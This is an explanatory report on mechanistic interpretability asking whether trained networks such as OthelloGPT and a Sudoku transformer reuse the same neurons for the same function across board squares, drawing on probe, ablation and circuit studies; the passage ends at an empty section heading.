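# Do neural networks reuse the same neurons for the same function at different input positions?

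## What it means for a network to reuse a neuron

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using many small computing elements, called neurons or units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, over many examples, until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The trained network often works well, but there is no accompanying explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain this by working out what the individual parts of a trained network compute.

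Many tasks require doing the same job in many places. A program that finds faces in photographs has to find them in the corner as well as in the middle, and a program that plays a board game has to apply the same rule all over the board. A human programmer would write the rule once and call it wherever it applies. A trained network might do something similar by using one set of neurons everywhere, but it might also hold a separate copy for each place, or learn a mix of unrelated rules that happen to cover the cases it met in training. The difference affects how hard the network is to understand, because each neuron needs its own explanation unless the same part recurs, in which case one explanation covers many neurons.

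### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function *f*. Its activation is therefore *a* = *f*(*w*·*x* + *b*). A common choice of *f* replaces every negative total with zero, so the neuron outputs zero unless the weighted sum is large enough, in which case it "fires". Training changes the weights *w* and the bias *b*, which determine which inputs make the neuron fire. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and each layer passes its results to the next.

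Much of the evidence on reuse comes from transformers, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation and which language models now use. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words or, in a game, moves. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer passes information to later layers through this vector, which does no processing itself.

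Each layer of a transformer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. The MLP contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at a single token and, when it fires, adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the same stream. Researchers say that the neuron "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. After the last layer, one more set of weights converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

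### Othello as a test case

Two players play Othello on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre at the start. According to Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu's *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a player must place each new disc on an empty square so that it flanks one or more opposing discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The flanked discs must lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line, and they flip to the player's colour after the move. For example, if a row contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order, Black may play on the empty square.

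Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on this game and called it OthelloGPT. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, adds that each layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384.

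OthelloGPT receives neither the rules nor a board. Its input represents each square as a token, such as 4 for A4 and 58 for H6, and doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4. Yet the move it ranks highest is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. The network therefore computes something equivalent or very close to the flanking rule, even on games that were not in its training data.

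### Three meanings of "input position"

The phrase "at different input positions" is ambiguous, and a good deal hangs on which meaning one takes. In a network that accepts a flat list of numbers, an input position is a slot in the list: entry 17, say. On a board it is a square. In a sequence it is a step, such as the seventeenth move. (Chess players also use "position" for the whole arrangement of pieces, for which "board state" is less confusing.)

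If a network takes in one number for each of 64 squares, each input slot corresponds to a square. In OthelloGPT, the slots are instead the steps of the game, and a square appears in the input only as the token that fills a slot, so the move D3 can appear at step 5 or at step 40.

The designer of a network can build in reuse. *Rotation equivariant vector field networks*, a 2016 paper on image recognition, defines weight tying as forcing weights to be shared across locations. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, do this by applying each small filter, perhaps 3 by 3 pixels, at every place in the image. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out, such a filter needs 9 weights however large the image is, whereas a neuron with its own connection to every pixel of a 16-by-16 image needs 256. If the image shifts by two pixels, the filter's detections also shift by two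 pixels, a property called translation equivariance. Designers can also leave the weights untied, as in the "free" convolutional layers examined in *Learning in the Machine* (2019), which process the same small patches but use a separate filter for each one.

Transformers also share weights, but across tokens. Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward network to each position "separately and identically", so if the residual streams at two positions are identical, the neurons produce the same outputs, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates in a short code example. The outputs can differ between positions only if the residual streams differ. The stream carries information about token order and whatever the attention heads have added.

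OthelloGPT uses the same neurons, with the same weights, at every move, so its design guarantees reuse across moves but not across squares. At each move, a single vector of 512 numbers has to describe the whole board, and each neuron has a free weight for every one of those numbers. No constraint links the weights that matter for square C3 to those that matter for F6, as it would in a convolutional network that takes in the board as a grid. Whether neurons are reused is therefore a trivial question for the moves of OthelloGPT and the squares of a convolutional network, but far from trivial for the squares of OthelloGPT.

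### Shared units, copies and local rules

A *shared unit* is one neuron, with one set of weights, that does the same job at several input positions. Convolutional filters are the obvious example. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes them as replicated units with a common weight vector. Since the network learns only one weight vector for these units, it is simplest to count them as one neuron applied many times.

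A *family of copies* is a set of separate neurons that compute the same pattern, each at its own place. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found an unusually complete family in an 8-layer transformer they trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. In its last layer, 91 neurons each fire when exactly one digit remains possible in one particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two. When one of these neurons fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount. The right digit usually has the highest score of the nine already, so the increase commits the network to filling that cell.

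Kniazev and Fijalkow checked this by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average value and observing what the network then fails to do. They took 1,000 puzzle states in which two cells were each down to their last digit, and ablated the neuron or neurons belonging to the cell that the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit there fell by 0.59 on average. The score for the other cell hardly moved, and if anything rose a little. Each copy serves its own cell only. (Ablation can understate a neuron's importance when the network has backups. Nanda saw hints of such redundancy in OthelloGPT, whose training included dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it does not lean too heavily on any one of them.)

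A *local rule* is a condition on a few specific squares that one neuron or a few neurons detect. It need not have a counterpart elsewhere on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work, a layer 1 neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 hold discs.

Examining one neuron cannot show whether it is a copy or a local rule. The Sudoku neuron for the cell in row 3, column 5 is a copy because the other 80 cells have neurons that do the same for them. One can test for this by shifting the pattern that a neuron detects by one square, looking for a second neuron that detects the shifted pattern, and repeating this across the board. A full set of matches would indicate a family of copies, while gaps and one-off conditions would point to local rules. A network could well contain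 both copies and local rules.

This test is hard to apply directly to raw weights. Copies at C3 and F6 respond to different parts of the residual stream, so their weights may look nothing alike. To see whether they do the same job, we must first express their weights in terms of squares.

### Reading the board out of the network

Linear probes make that translation possible. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact from a network's activations, in this case what occupies a given square. It is essentially a weighted sum for each possible answer. The weights form a direction in the residual stream, so a good probe for "D3 is empty" also shows which direction carries that information.

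Li and colleagues trained linear probes on OthelloGPT to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Using a small neural network as the probe reduced the error to below 2%, which suggested that OthelloGPT stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes did badly because of the choice of labels. OthelloGPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes each square as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of whoever moves next. The direction that represents a black disc at one step therefore represents a white disc at the next, so no linear probe for "black" can work across moves.

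With the new labels, linear probes identify the state of each square with 90.9% accuracy after the first layer, 99% after the fifth and 99.6% at best. Guessing each square's most likely state at each step gives 61.8%. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own 8-layer model and got accuracies within about 0.1 percentage points of these at every layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all seven language models they tested on Othello learned the board layout.

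A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also edited the stream. They added the corresponding direction at every layer to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors averaged 0.10 per board, against 2.72 without the edit, so the network relies on these directions when it predicts moves.

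This finding matters for reuse because tied weights guarantee only that a neuron performs the same calculation at every move. That calculation is useful at every move only if the same situation is represented the same way in the residual stream. Because the network encodes pieces as "mine" or "yours", a neuron that helps Black at move 21 can also help White at move 22. It would be the wrong neuron for White if the network encoded pieces as black or white.

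The question of reuse also applies to the 64 × 3 = 192 probe directions, one for each state of each square, which could be unrelated or share structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds every direction from one vector for the square and one for its state. It still reached 99% accuracy, with about 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. Roughly 60% of the squares' nearest neighbours among these vectors were true neighbours on the board, many more than in control experiments.

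That layout does not come from the way the squares are numbered. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained a transformer on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square labels, and the network learned the same board layout for both, up to a rotation. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions), which rose to 0.98 after a single rotation at each layer. Random directions reach 0.68 under the same treatment.

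Orderly neurons could easily build on an orderly code for squares, but such a code does not show that the neurons are orderly. Lee and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that OthelloGPT computes with separate square and state vectors.

### How much repetition the flanking rule contains

Othello is a good place to look for reuse because we can count exactly how often its rule repeats. A move is legal if there is at least one flanking pattern, which is an empty square followed by a line of one to six opposing discs and then one of the player's own discs.

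A pattern with *n* opposing discs covers *n* + 2 squares, so it fits into a row or column of eight squares in 7 − *n* ways, from six ways for one disc down to one way for six. That makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 placements per line in each direction. The eight rows and eight columns can each be read in two directions, so the total for rows and columns is (8 + 8) × 2 × 21 = 672.

A diagonal pattern with *n* opposing discs spans *n* + 2 rows and *n* + 2 columns. Its starting square therefore has 7 − *n* possible rows and 7 − *n* possible columns, or (7 − *n*)² placements. Summing over the six lengths gives 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 91 patterns per direction, or 364 for the four diagonal directions. The total is 672 + 364 = 1,036 patterns.

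| Opposing discs in the line | Placements per straight direction | Placements per diagonal direction | All eight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 36 | 336 |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 260 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 | 192 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 132 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 36 |
| Total | 168 | 91 | 1,036 |

At most 960 of these patterns can make a move legal, because the four centre squares are never empty and 19 patterns start from each of them. That is an average of 16 patterns for each of the 60 playable squares.

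Sliding a pattern across the board changes neither its direction nor its length, so the 1,036 patterns are translated copies of only 8 × 6 = 48 templates. The template "one opposing disc, to the right" fits in 48 places, while a diagonal with six opposing discs fits in only one, so it has no translated copies that could share a neuron. If rotations and reflections of the board are also allowed, the eight directions reduce to two kinds, straight and diagonal, and 12 templates remain.

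OthelloGPT demonstrably exploits one symmetry of the game. If the network coded discs as black and white, there would be 2,072 patterns, with each one appearing once for each player, but the mine-and-yours code removes this doubling. It is much less clear whether training also leads the network to exploit the sliding symmetry. It doesn't need to, because a single layer has 2,048 neurons, more than twice the number of patterns that can occur. That leaves room for a separate neuron for each pattern, and researchers have found neurons that detect individual patterns. If those neurons are families of copies, they should sort into sets that match the 48 templates, with members all over the board. If they are local rules, some patterns will have several detectors and others none, and findings about one square will be a poor guide to the next.

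## The case that recurring neuron groups are modular circuits

If the detectors for the 48 templates do recur across the board's squares, the most optimistic reading is that each recurring group is a component with a definite input and output. A researcher who had worked out how the group operates at one square could then apply the explanation to all the others. Nanda gives the fullest statement of this view for game-playing networks.

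### A board in the middle of the network

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of connected components that together do an identifiable job. In 2023 Nanda defined a *modular* circuit as one that starts or ends at an intermediate activation, partway through the network. An end-to-end circuit runs from the input tokens to the output logits. Almost all earlier work on transformers had studied end-to-end circuits, such as the induction heads that help a language model continue a passage it has already seen, because people can read a network's inputs and outputs without further analysis.

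Nanda compares the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. Studying only end-to-end circuits is like treating the source as one enormous block and working out which sections to ignore. Finding the program's variables would be better. Once a researcher knows which direction in the residual stream carries "D3 is empty", they can study separately how earlier layers compute that value and how later layers use it. Each of these circuits involves fewer layers. The circuits are also composable, meaning that a researcher can fit two of them together by knowing their inputs and outputs, without knowing how the rest of the network produced the inputs.

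OthelloGPT has variables of this kind. By about layer 4, its residual stream has, by Nanda's count, 64 directions for whose disc is on a square and 60 for whether a square is empty (the four centre squares never are). Together they take up 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, nearly a quarter. Edits by Nanda and colleagues showed that later components read from these directions. Nanda concludes that a world model implies modularity, in that "many early circuits together compute a single world model" and many late circuits each use it.

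The counts for the flanking rule show why this arrangement is useful. A pattern with *n* opposing discs involves *n* + 2 squares, so the 1,036 patterns involve 4,648 squares in total, and an average square belongs to about 73 patterns. The disc on D3 may have flipped several times during a game. If the network works out its current owner once and writes the answer to the stream, the detector for any pattern that includes D3 can read it there. Without a common board, each detector would have to reconstruct the history of D3 for itself. The detectors reuse a value, much as many formulas in a spreadsheet can refer to one cell, but they may have nothing else in common.

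Nanda's definition requires an interface inside the network but not repetition across squares. A neuron that reads three particular squares and raises the score of one move, as L5N1393 appears to do, counts as a modular circuit even if no other neuron does the same thing elsewhere on the board. A network with a thousand idiosyncratic rules would count as thoroughly modular if they all read from the same board representation. The board representation is therefore good evidence for modularity as Nanda defines it, but it is not evidence that neurons recur.

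The division between early layers that compute the board and later layers that use it is also not clean. Nanda sometimes had to edit the residual stream before layer 4 to change the network's moves, but in other cases the network had not finished computing the board before layer 5. The probe directions are also approximate. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the true one might still classify squares well, and a probe for "this corner is occupied" may partly detect whether neighbouring squares are occupied, because a corner can only fill after one of its neighbours has.

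There is more reason to expect clean modules among the neurons that read the board state than among those that write it. A transformer cannot compute each board from the finished previous one, as a person programming Othello would. A commenter explained why in a reply to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report that favours the rival view of many independent local rules. By the layer at which the network can look back at finished boards from earlier moves, it has already finished the current board. A self-contained "flip calculator" would need its own past outputs as inputs, but these are not available in time, so the network has to compute flips from partly worked-out boards.

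Some division of labour is still visible. Because the residual stream is the sum of every component's output, Nanda could measure how much each layer pushed each square towards "mine" or "yours". In one game, the MLP layers usually contributed little but strongly affected a stripe of discs that the opponent had just captured. Based on that single game, he suggested as a lead to follow up that MLPs may work out captures and attention may collect the results across moves.

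### Families of neurons in vision

The best precedent for this kind of repetition comes from image recognition. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that many neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, are transformed versions of one another. For example, the network has ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. When an image that makes one of them fire is rotated, the others fire in turn. Other groups of neurons detect the same feature at different sizes or in different hues, and the middle layers contain many mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts.

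The connections repeat along with the responses. If *T* is a rotation, and *W*(*a* → *b*) is the weight from neuron *a* to neuron *b* in the next layer, then approximately

*W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)).

One family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Each member has positive weights for fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, and rotating this pattern of weights gives the next member. So a whole circuit recurs, which is much closer to what the optimistic view requires than a shared board is.

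Olah and colleagues liken such a family to "the same inlined function repeated throughout the code". A compiler inlines a function by pasting its body into every place that calls it, so the finished program contains many copies instead of one shared routine. In this report's terms, the analogy describes a family of copies rather than a shared unit. Understanding one copy still saves a researcher most of the work of understanding the others.

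To test this idea, Olah and colleagues also trained a second network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotations, and checked whether it would learn the same families of neurons that InceptionV1 had formed without that constraint. In the layer they examined, it learned counterparts of many of them, including the curve detectors. The second network classified images very badly, which they attributed to a lack of tuning, so the experiment supports their account of which features form but doesn't show whether building in rotations helps.

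The relevant transformation in Othello is a shift across the board, and shifted copies are the one kind that InceptionV1 did not have to learn, because its convolutional design supplies them. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, is the closer parallel. When researchers train such a network on images, its first layer learns the same edge detectors repeatedly at different places, orientations and scales. Like OthelloGPT, this network has no built-in link between positions, so its repeated detectors are direct evidence that training alone can produce shifted copies.

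This evidence is about first layers, though, where researchers can look directly at the weights on the pixels. Whether the same detector is useful at every position also depends on the input. An edge in a photograph looks much the same wherever it falls, but the centre of an Othello board is never empty and the rim fills late, so the most useful detector at C3 may not be the most useful one at A3. Even in vision, some families are missing members, some members have slightly different wiring, and Olah and colleagues chose several of the circuits they illustrate because the weights were unusually clean.

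### A shared code for squares and discs

The strongest recent evidence that OthelloGPT itself contains repeated structure is the tensor product probe of Lee and colleagues, which builds all 192 probe directions from common parts. Its score for state *c* on square *s* is

score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**_c.

Here **r**ₛ is a vector for the square, **f**_c is a vector for the square's state (Lee and colleagues call the states "colours"), and **B** is a "binding matrix" that records which state goes with which square. The square and colour vectors are the same for every board state, so only **B** changes. The probe computes **B** from the residual stream with a fixed linear map. The scheme goes back to Smolensky, who proposed in 1990 that a network could store a structure by multiplying a vector for each role (here, a square) by a vector for whatever fills it, and adding the products.

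As a small example, let the colour vectors be (1, 1) for mine, (1, −1) for yours and (−2, 0) for empty. The first number separates occupied from empty squares and the second separates mine from yours, as in Lee and colleagues' trained colour vectors. Suppose square C3, with vector (1, 0), is mine and square D3, with vector (0, 1), is empty. Multiplying each square vector by its colour vector and adding the results gives a binding matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−2, 0). To read C3, the probe selects the first row and compares it with the three colour vectors, which gives scores of 2 for mine, 0 for yours and −2 for empty.

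With two dimensions for two squares, the matrix is a table with one row per square. If we add a third square, E3, with vector (0.6, 0.8) and one of your discs on it, E3 has to share the two existing rows, which become (1.6, 0.4) and (−1.2, −0.8).

| Square and true state | Score for mine | Score for yours | Score for empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3, mine | 2.0 | 1.2 | −3.2 |
| D3, empty | −2.0 | −0.4 | 2.4 |
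| E3, yours | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All three readings are still correct, but the margins are smaller, and E3's is only 0.4. Because compression reduces the margins, a probe that compresses heavily and stays accurate would be informative about the code it reads.

Lee and colleagues' main probe uses 52 numbers for each of the 64 squares and 2 for each of the 3 colours. It has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, while the linear probe has 192 × 512 = 98,304. Both reach 99% accuracy.

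Lee and colleagues then used the probe to edit the network's representation of the board on 1,000 held-out samples. In each sample, they picked an occupied square at random and either changed the disc's owner or removed the disc, keeping only edits that left a possible board and changed the set of legal moves. Each edit replaces the old colour vector with the new one in the binding matrix and adds the corresponding change to the residual stream at every layer. In the small example, changing C3 from mine to yours means adding (0, −2) to its row, and adding the same vector to any other square's row would change a disc there from mine to yours. After the edits, the network's moves matched the altered board with close to zero errors, even when several edits were combined.

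*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same scheme to language. It uses subject, verb and object as the roles and fits a tensor product code to the sentence representations of six models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. With four dimensions for three roles, each role can have its own dimension, so any economy has to come from using the same vector for a word wherever it appears in the sentence.

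### From a shared code to shared neurons

Even if the network uses one code for "mine" on all 64 squares, it doesn't necessarily process that code with one set of neurons, or even one pattern of wiring. The compression is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, and a shared code can feed any kind of neuron.

A square has three possible states, but as Lee and colleagues point out, two directions are enough to tell them apart because only the differences between the scores matter. Without the redundant third direction, a linear probe would need 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The tensor product probe has 86% as many, not 58%, and the rest of the apparent reduction comes from dropping the redundant direction. The tensor product probe also compresses the squares little, using 52 dimensions for 64 squares. Lee and colleagues show that with 64 dimensions, the probe merely relabels the linear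 probe's directions, like the two-row table for two squares.

In one of their control experiments, they assigned a separate random vector to each combination of square and state, represented each board as a sum of these vectors, and trained a tensor product probe on the result. The probe again reached 99% accuracy, even though nothing in this artificial code relates "D3 is mine" to "E3 is mine". High accuracy with a mildly compressed probe therefore cannot show that OthelloGPT shares a code across squares.

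Lee and colleagues also checked whether the 192 linear directions were just easy to compress. Truncated singular value decomposition, a general-purpose method, reached only 85% accuracy with the same number of parameters and needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This favours the structured probe, but the comparison is not quite even. At that size, the general method passes the board through 80 numbers, while the binding matrix has 52 × 2 = 104. Truncation also preserves the probe's weights as closely as possible, which may not best preserve its accuracy.

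The edits don't decide the matter either. Ordinary linear probes did just as well in the same test, so the test confirms that the network uses these directions but isn't evidence for a common code over 192 separate ones. Lee and colleagues also tried ten strengths for each edit on every sample, which makes near-perfect results easier to get.

The board-like layout of the square vectors is the hardest part of the evidence for a sceptic to explain away. Lee and colleagues measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts the similarity of their vectors. Across all pairs of squares, distance accounts for 54% of the variation in similarity in OthelloGPT, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random discs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar grid without a tensor product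 probe. When the ordinary probe directions are plotted in two dimensions, those for adjacent squares lie next to each other, and the rows and columns form rough lines.

Even with such a code, a neuron needs input weights along the direction for "D3 is yours" to detect your disc on D3, and weights along another direction to detect one on E3, even if both directions contain the same colour vector. A neuron could respond equally to your discs on every square by adding up all 64 directions, but its output would then reflect only how many discs you have, not where they are. Each neuron produces one number per move and writes along one fixed direction, so if it fired for a flanking pattern anywhere on the board, later layers could not determine from its output which square had become playable. For this job, a shared code makes families of similar neurons for different squares more plausible than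 single neurons shared across squares.

It also suggests what such a family would look like. If neurons at C3 and F6 are copies, and the code factorizes as the probe assumes, then replacing the square vectors around C3 with those around F6 should turn the C3 neuron's input weights into the F6 neuron's. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and left the relation between the code and the network's mechanisms to future work.

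### When a list of rules is an algorithm

The remaining argument for the modular view is that the strongest apparent evidence against it may be compatible with it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports many rules tied to particular squares, including one that doesn't carry over to shifted positions on the board, and interprets this as a sign that the network has no compact algorithm. One reader replied to the post that an algorithm running in parallel would look the same.

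The reader's example is an ordinary program for checking legal moves, made of a few nested loops. It runs as a long series of small local checks, and someone without the source code could recognize the algorithm only from their order. A parallel machine does all the checks at once, so there is no order to recognize and the checks look like unrelated local computations. Textbook circuits for adding two numbers in a fixed number of steps look similar, because each element performs a trivial logical operation that doesn't look like part of an addition by itself.

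In circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies such circuits, each circuit accepts inputs of only one size. Solving a problem at every size therefore takes an infinite family of circuits, which could in principle all be completely different. Theorists call the family *uniform* if a single program can generate all its members, and on this view that program is the algorithm. The reader suggested that, by analogy, OthelloGPT's list of heuristics may be a crisp algorithm after all if a short description can generate it.

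The flanking rule shows what such a description would look like. A program can loop over the 60 playable squares, the eight directions and the lengths from one to six, adding a detector whenever the line fits on the board. These three loops run through 2,880 combinations and produce the 960 patterns that can make a move legal. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines its rules for flipped discs in a similarly compact form, with a tile, a direction and the number of discs to flip. A network with one neuron for each of the 960 patterns would contain only local detectors, but a few lines of code would describe them all.

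This is a good reply to anyone who infers from local neurons alone that there is no algorithm. It is weaker as positive evidence because "short" is a matter of degree. OthelloGPT has one board size, so the formal notion of uniformity does not strictly apply to it, and any finite list can be generated by some program, even one that just prints the list. The evidence therefore depends on how much shorter the program is than the list. Every missing detector, odd threshold or one-off condition makes the program longer, so the algorithm would still be recognizable with a few exceptions, but with hundreds the program would be little more than a list.

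The description must fit the neurons as well as the game. Othello has short rules, so any network that predicts legal moves almost perfectly computes something with a short description, even if its internals are chaotic. The three loops show that a regular solution exists, but not that training found it. Training does not directly favor such a solution, because each detector learns from the boards on which its own pattern matters, and the generating rule appears nowhere in the network for training to reward. The reader acknowledged this and stated the claim as a conditional, adding that it would be very interesting if gradient descent, the standard training method, favored such solutions.

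In the earlier reply about finished boards, the writer also doubted that a general rule would be any simpler for OthelloGPT than a separate set of conditions for each square. The network must check every square in a single pass, so it would have to apply the general rule many times at once, which is not obviously simpler. If that is right, a full family of copies is about as close to a reusable function as this kind of network can come when it checks for legal moves.

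## The case that a network learns a separate rule for each place on the board

OthelloGPT may contain many separate rules, each covering a few squares, with no common plan behind them. This would differ from a full set of copies of the same rule, which a few lines of code could describe. Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager argue for separate rules in their 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Their best guess is that the network adds up many heuristics, rules that are usually right but sometimes wrong, to reach the right answer. They could not rule out that it also learns a single compact algorithm.

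Two working notes accompanying the report trace how OthelloGPT computes what is on the board. The report also covers how the network then finds the legal moves.

### One rule in one column

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from a single square in a single game. After the sixth move, which went to A4, a probe on the first layer's output rates "mine" and "yours" about equally likely for C4. One layer later, the probe correctly reads "yours". (Researchers number layers from zero, so this second layer is layer 1, and L1N421 is neuron 421 in it.)

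The change comes from the layer 1 MLP, which contributes −0.77 along the direction for "C4 is mine". The attention heads contribute +0.19, and the residual stream coming into the layer contributes −0.07. A few neurons account for most of the MLP's contribution, and L1N421 contributes the most. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine" and towards "yours". Rows are lettered from the top down, so these three squares are directly below A4.

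L1N421 fires because of the move to A4. The starting vector of the A4 token pushes L1N421 towards firing. The same vector also activates L0N260, a first-layer neuron that fires when a player has just moved to A4, and L0N260's output pushes L1N421 further towards firing. L1N421 then labels the squares below A4 as "yours", which is correct if the move captured them, because the other player moves next.

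This rule explains only 20–25% of the change in C4, even in the example that led to its discovery. L1N421 supplies about 37% of the change. Its own input totals 3.62, of which the A4 token supplies 1.00 directly and the first-layer MLP, mainly through L0N260, supplies 1.12. Together these make up roughly 60% of the input, and 60% of 37% is 22%. First-layer attention heads supply the remaining 1.50 in about equal shares, without an interpretation in the note. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, account for another 30% of the MLP's effect and also push several squares below A4 towards "yours", so at least three neurons overlap on this one column.

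A move to A4 may capture discs along the top row or on one of two diagonals, and none in the column. The note therefore checks what happens after the move to A4 in 50 games and finds 13 exceptions to the simple rule.

| Squares below A4 after the move | Games | L1N421 | Effect on the board representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both "yours" | 37 | fires | pushes both the right way |
| B4 or C4 empty | 6 | silent | none |
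| B4 or C4 "mine" | 7 | fires | pushes at least one the wrong way |

This rule fits all 50 games: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". L1N421 fires in 44 games and is right about both B4 and C4 in 37 of them (84%). Later layers correct the error in the other seven games, but in six of those the probe does not settle on the correct owner until layer 3 or 4.

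The note also explains most of the games in which L1N421 does not fire. In five of the six, B4 is the empty square, and another first-layer neuron, L0N377, fires in exactly those five. L0N377 fires by default after a move to A4, and it inhibits L1N421 more strongly than L0N260 excites it. If B4 was played earlier, three attention heads carry a large negative signal from that step to L0N377, which then does not fire, so L1N421 can. In the sixth game C4 is the empty square, and how the network checks C4 remains unknown.

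When L1N421 fires, that is good but not conclusive evidence that a capture took place, so the neuron is a heuristic in the sense that Lin and colleagues intend. Its rule does not depend on who owned the discs at B4 and C4, or on whether one of the mover's own discs closes the line. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) therefore overstates what L1N421 does when it describes this mechanism as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs.

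One neuron is weak evidence for a claim about thousands. Lin and colleagues call it natural to suppose that the network aggregates many similar rules, but they leave testing this to future work. They also report that, across different games, probe readings for many squares swing back and forth between layers 0 and 4, as they would if fallible rules were correcting one another. This support is limited because they trained their probes on layer 6 and applied them to every other layer, and they acknowledge that a separate probe for each layer might give somewhat different results. A regular algorithm that worked from provisional results would also make the readings swing.

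### One detector for every move

L0N260 belongs to a much more orderly group. For each move in one game, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* finds the first-layer neuron that contributes most strongly against "this square is blank" for the square just filled. A neuron counted as a detector if its contribution was more than 100 times the average size for the layer and it made no large contribution at any other step. Exactly one neuron met both conditions for each square. L0N1442 responds to B3, for example, and L0N1198 to B5. A manual check of 20 games found the same neurons responding to the same squares.

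The network therefore seems to have 60 of these "move detectors", about 3% of the first layer's neurons, with one for every square except the four in the centre. Mandal (2024), in *Ponderings on OthelloGPT*, had already noticed first-layer neurons that each line up with the "blank" direction of one square.

These detectors are a complete family of copies, one for each playable square. Each fires when the current token is its square and marks that square as not blank. "Bag of heuristics" describes them poorly, because they are exact and all follow the same rule.

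An experiment on a smaller network suggests that the members of such a family are interchangeable. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a transformer on 6-by-6 Othello and replaced its MLPs with transcoders, which are wider substitutes in which only a few units are active at a time. Two of the first-layer units detected moves to two different squares. At one step of one game, Zhang swapped their activations, so that the network received the signal for a move the player had not made. The total probability of the moves that were legal only because of the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move that would have been legal only after the substitute move rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The effect is large and specific, but it comes from a single swap, and the transcoder units are not the network's original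 neurons.

Move detectors are less informative about space, however, because each one responds to a single token and does not depend on neighbouring squares. Shuffling the names of all the squares would leave the family just as regular. The family shows that training can produce the same small function 60 times, but not that training will reproduce a pattern of several squares at different positions on the board.

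The network handles squares filled on earlier moves differently, since the current token no longer identifies them. The note found that attention heads divide this work by time, not by square as Mandal had guessed they might. Head 2 in the first layer reads the token from one move ago and writes "not blank" for that token's square, and head 3 does the same for two moves ago. Other heads attend to older moves, but the note does not verify that they do the same job. One head can serve every square because the direction of the vector it passes on depends on the square, whereas a neuron can only scale one fixed vector. So to record which squares are full, OthelloGPT uses separate copies for each square for the latest move, but shared components for at least the two moves before it.

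### Neurons that detect legal moves

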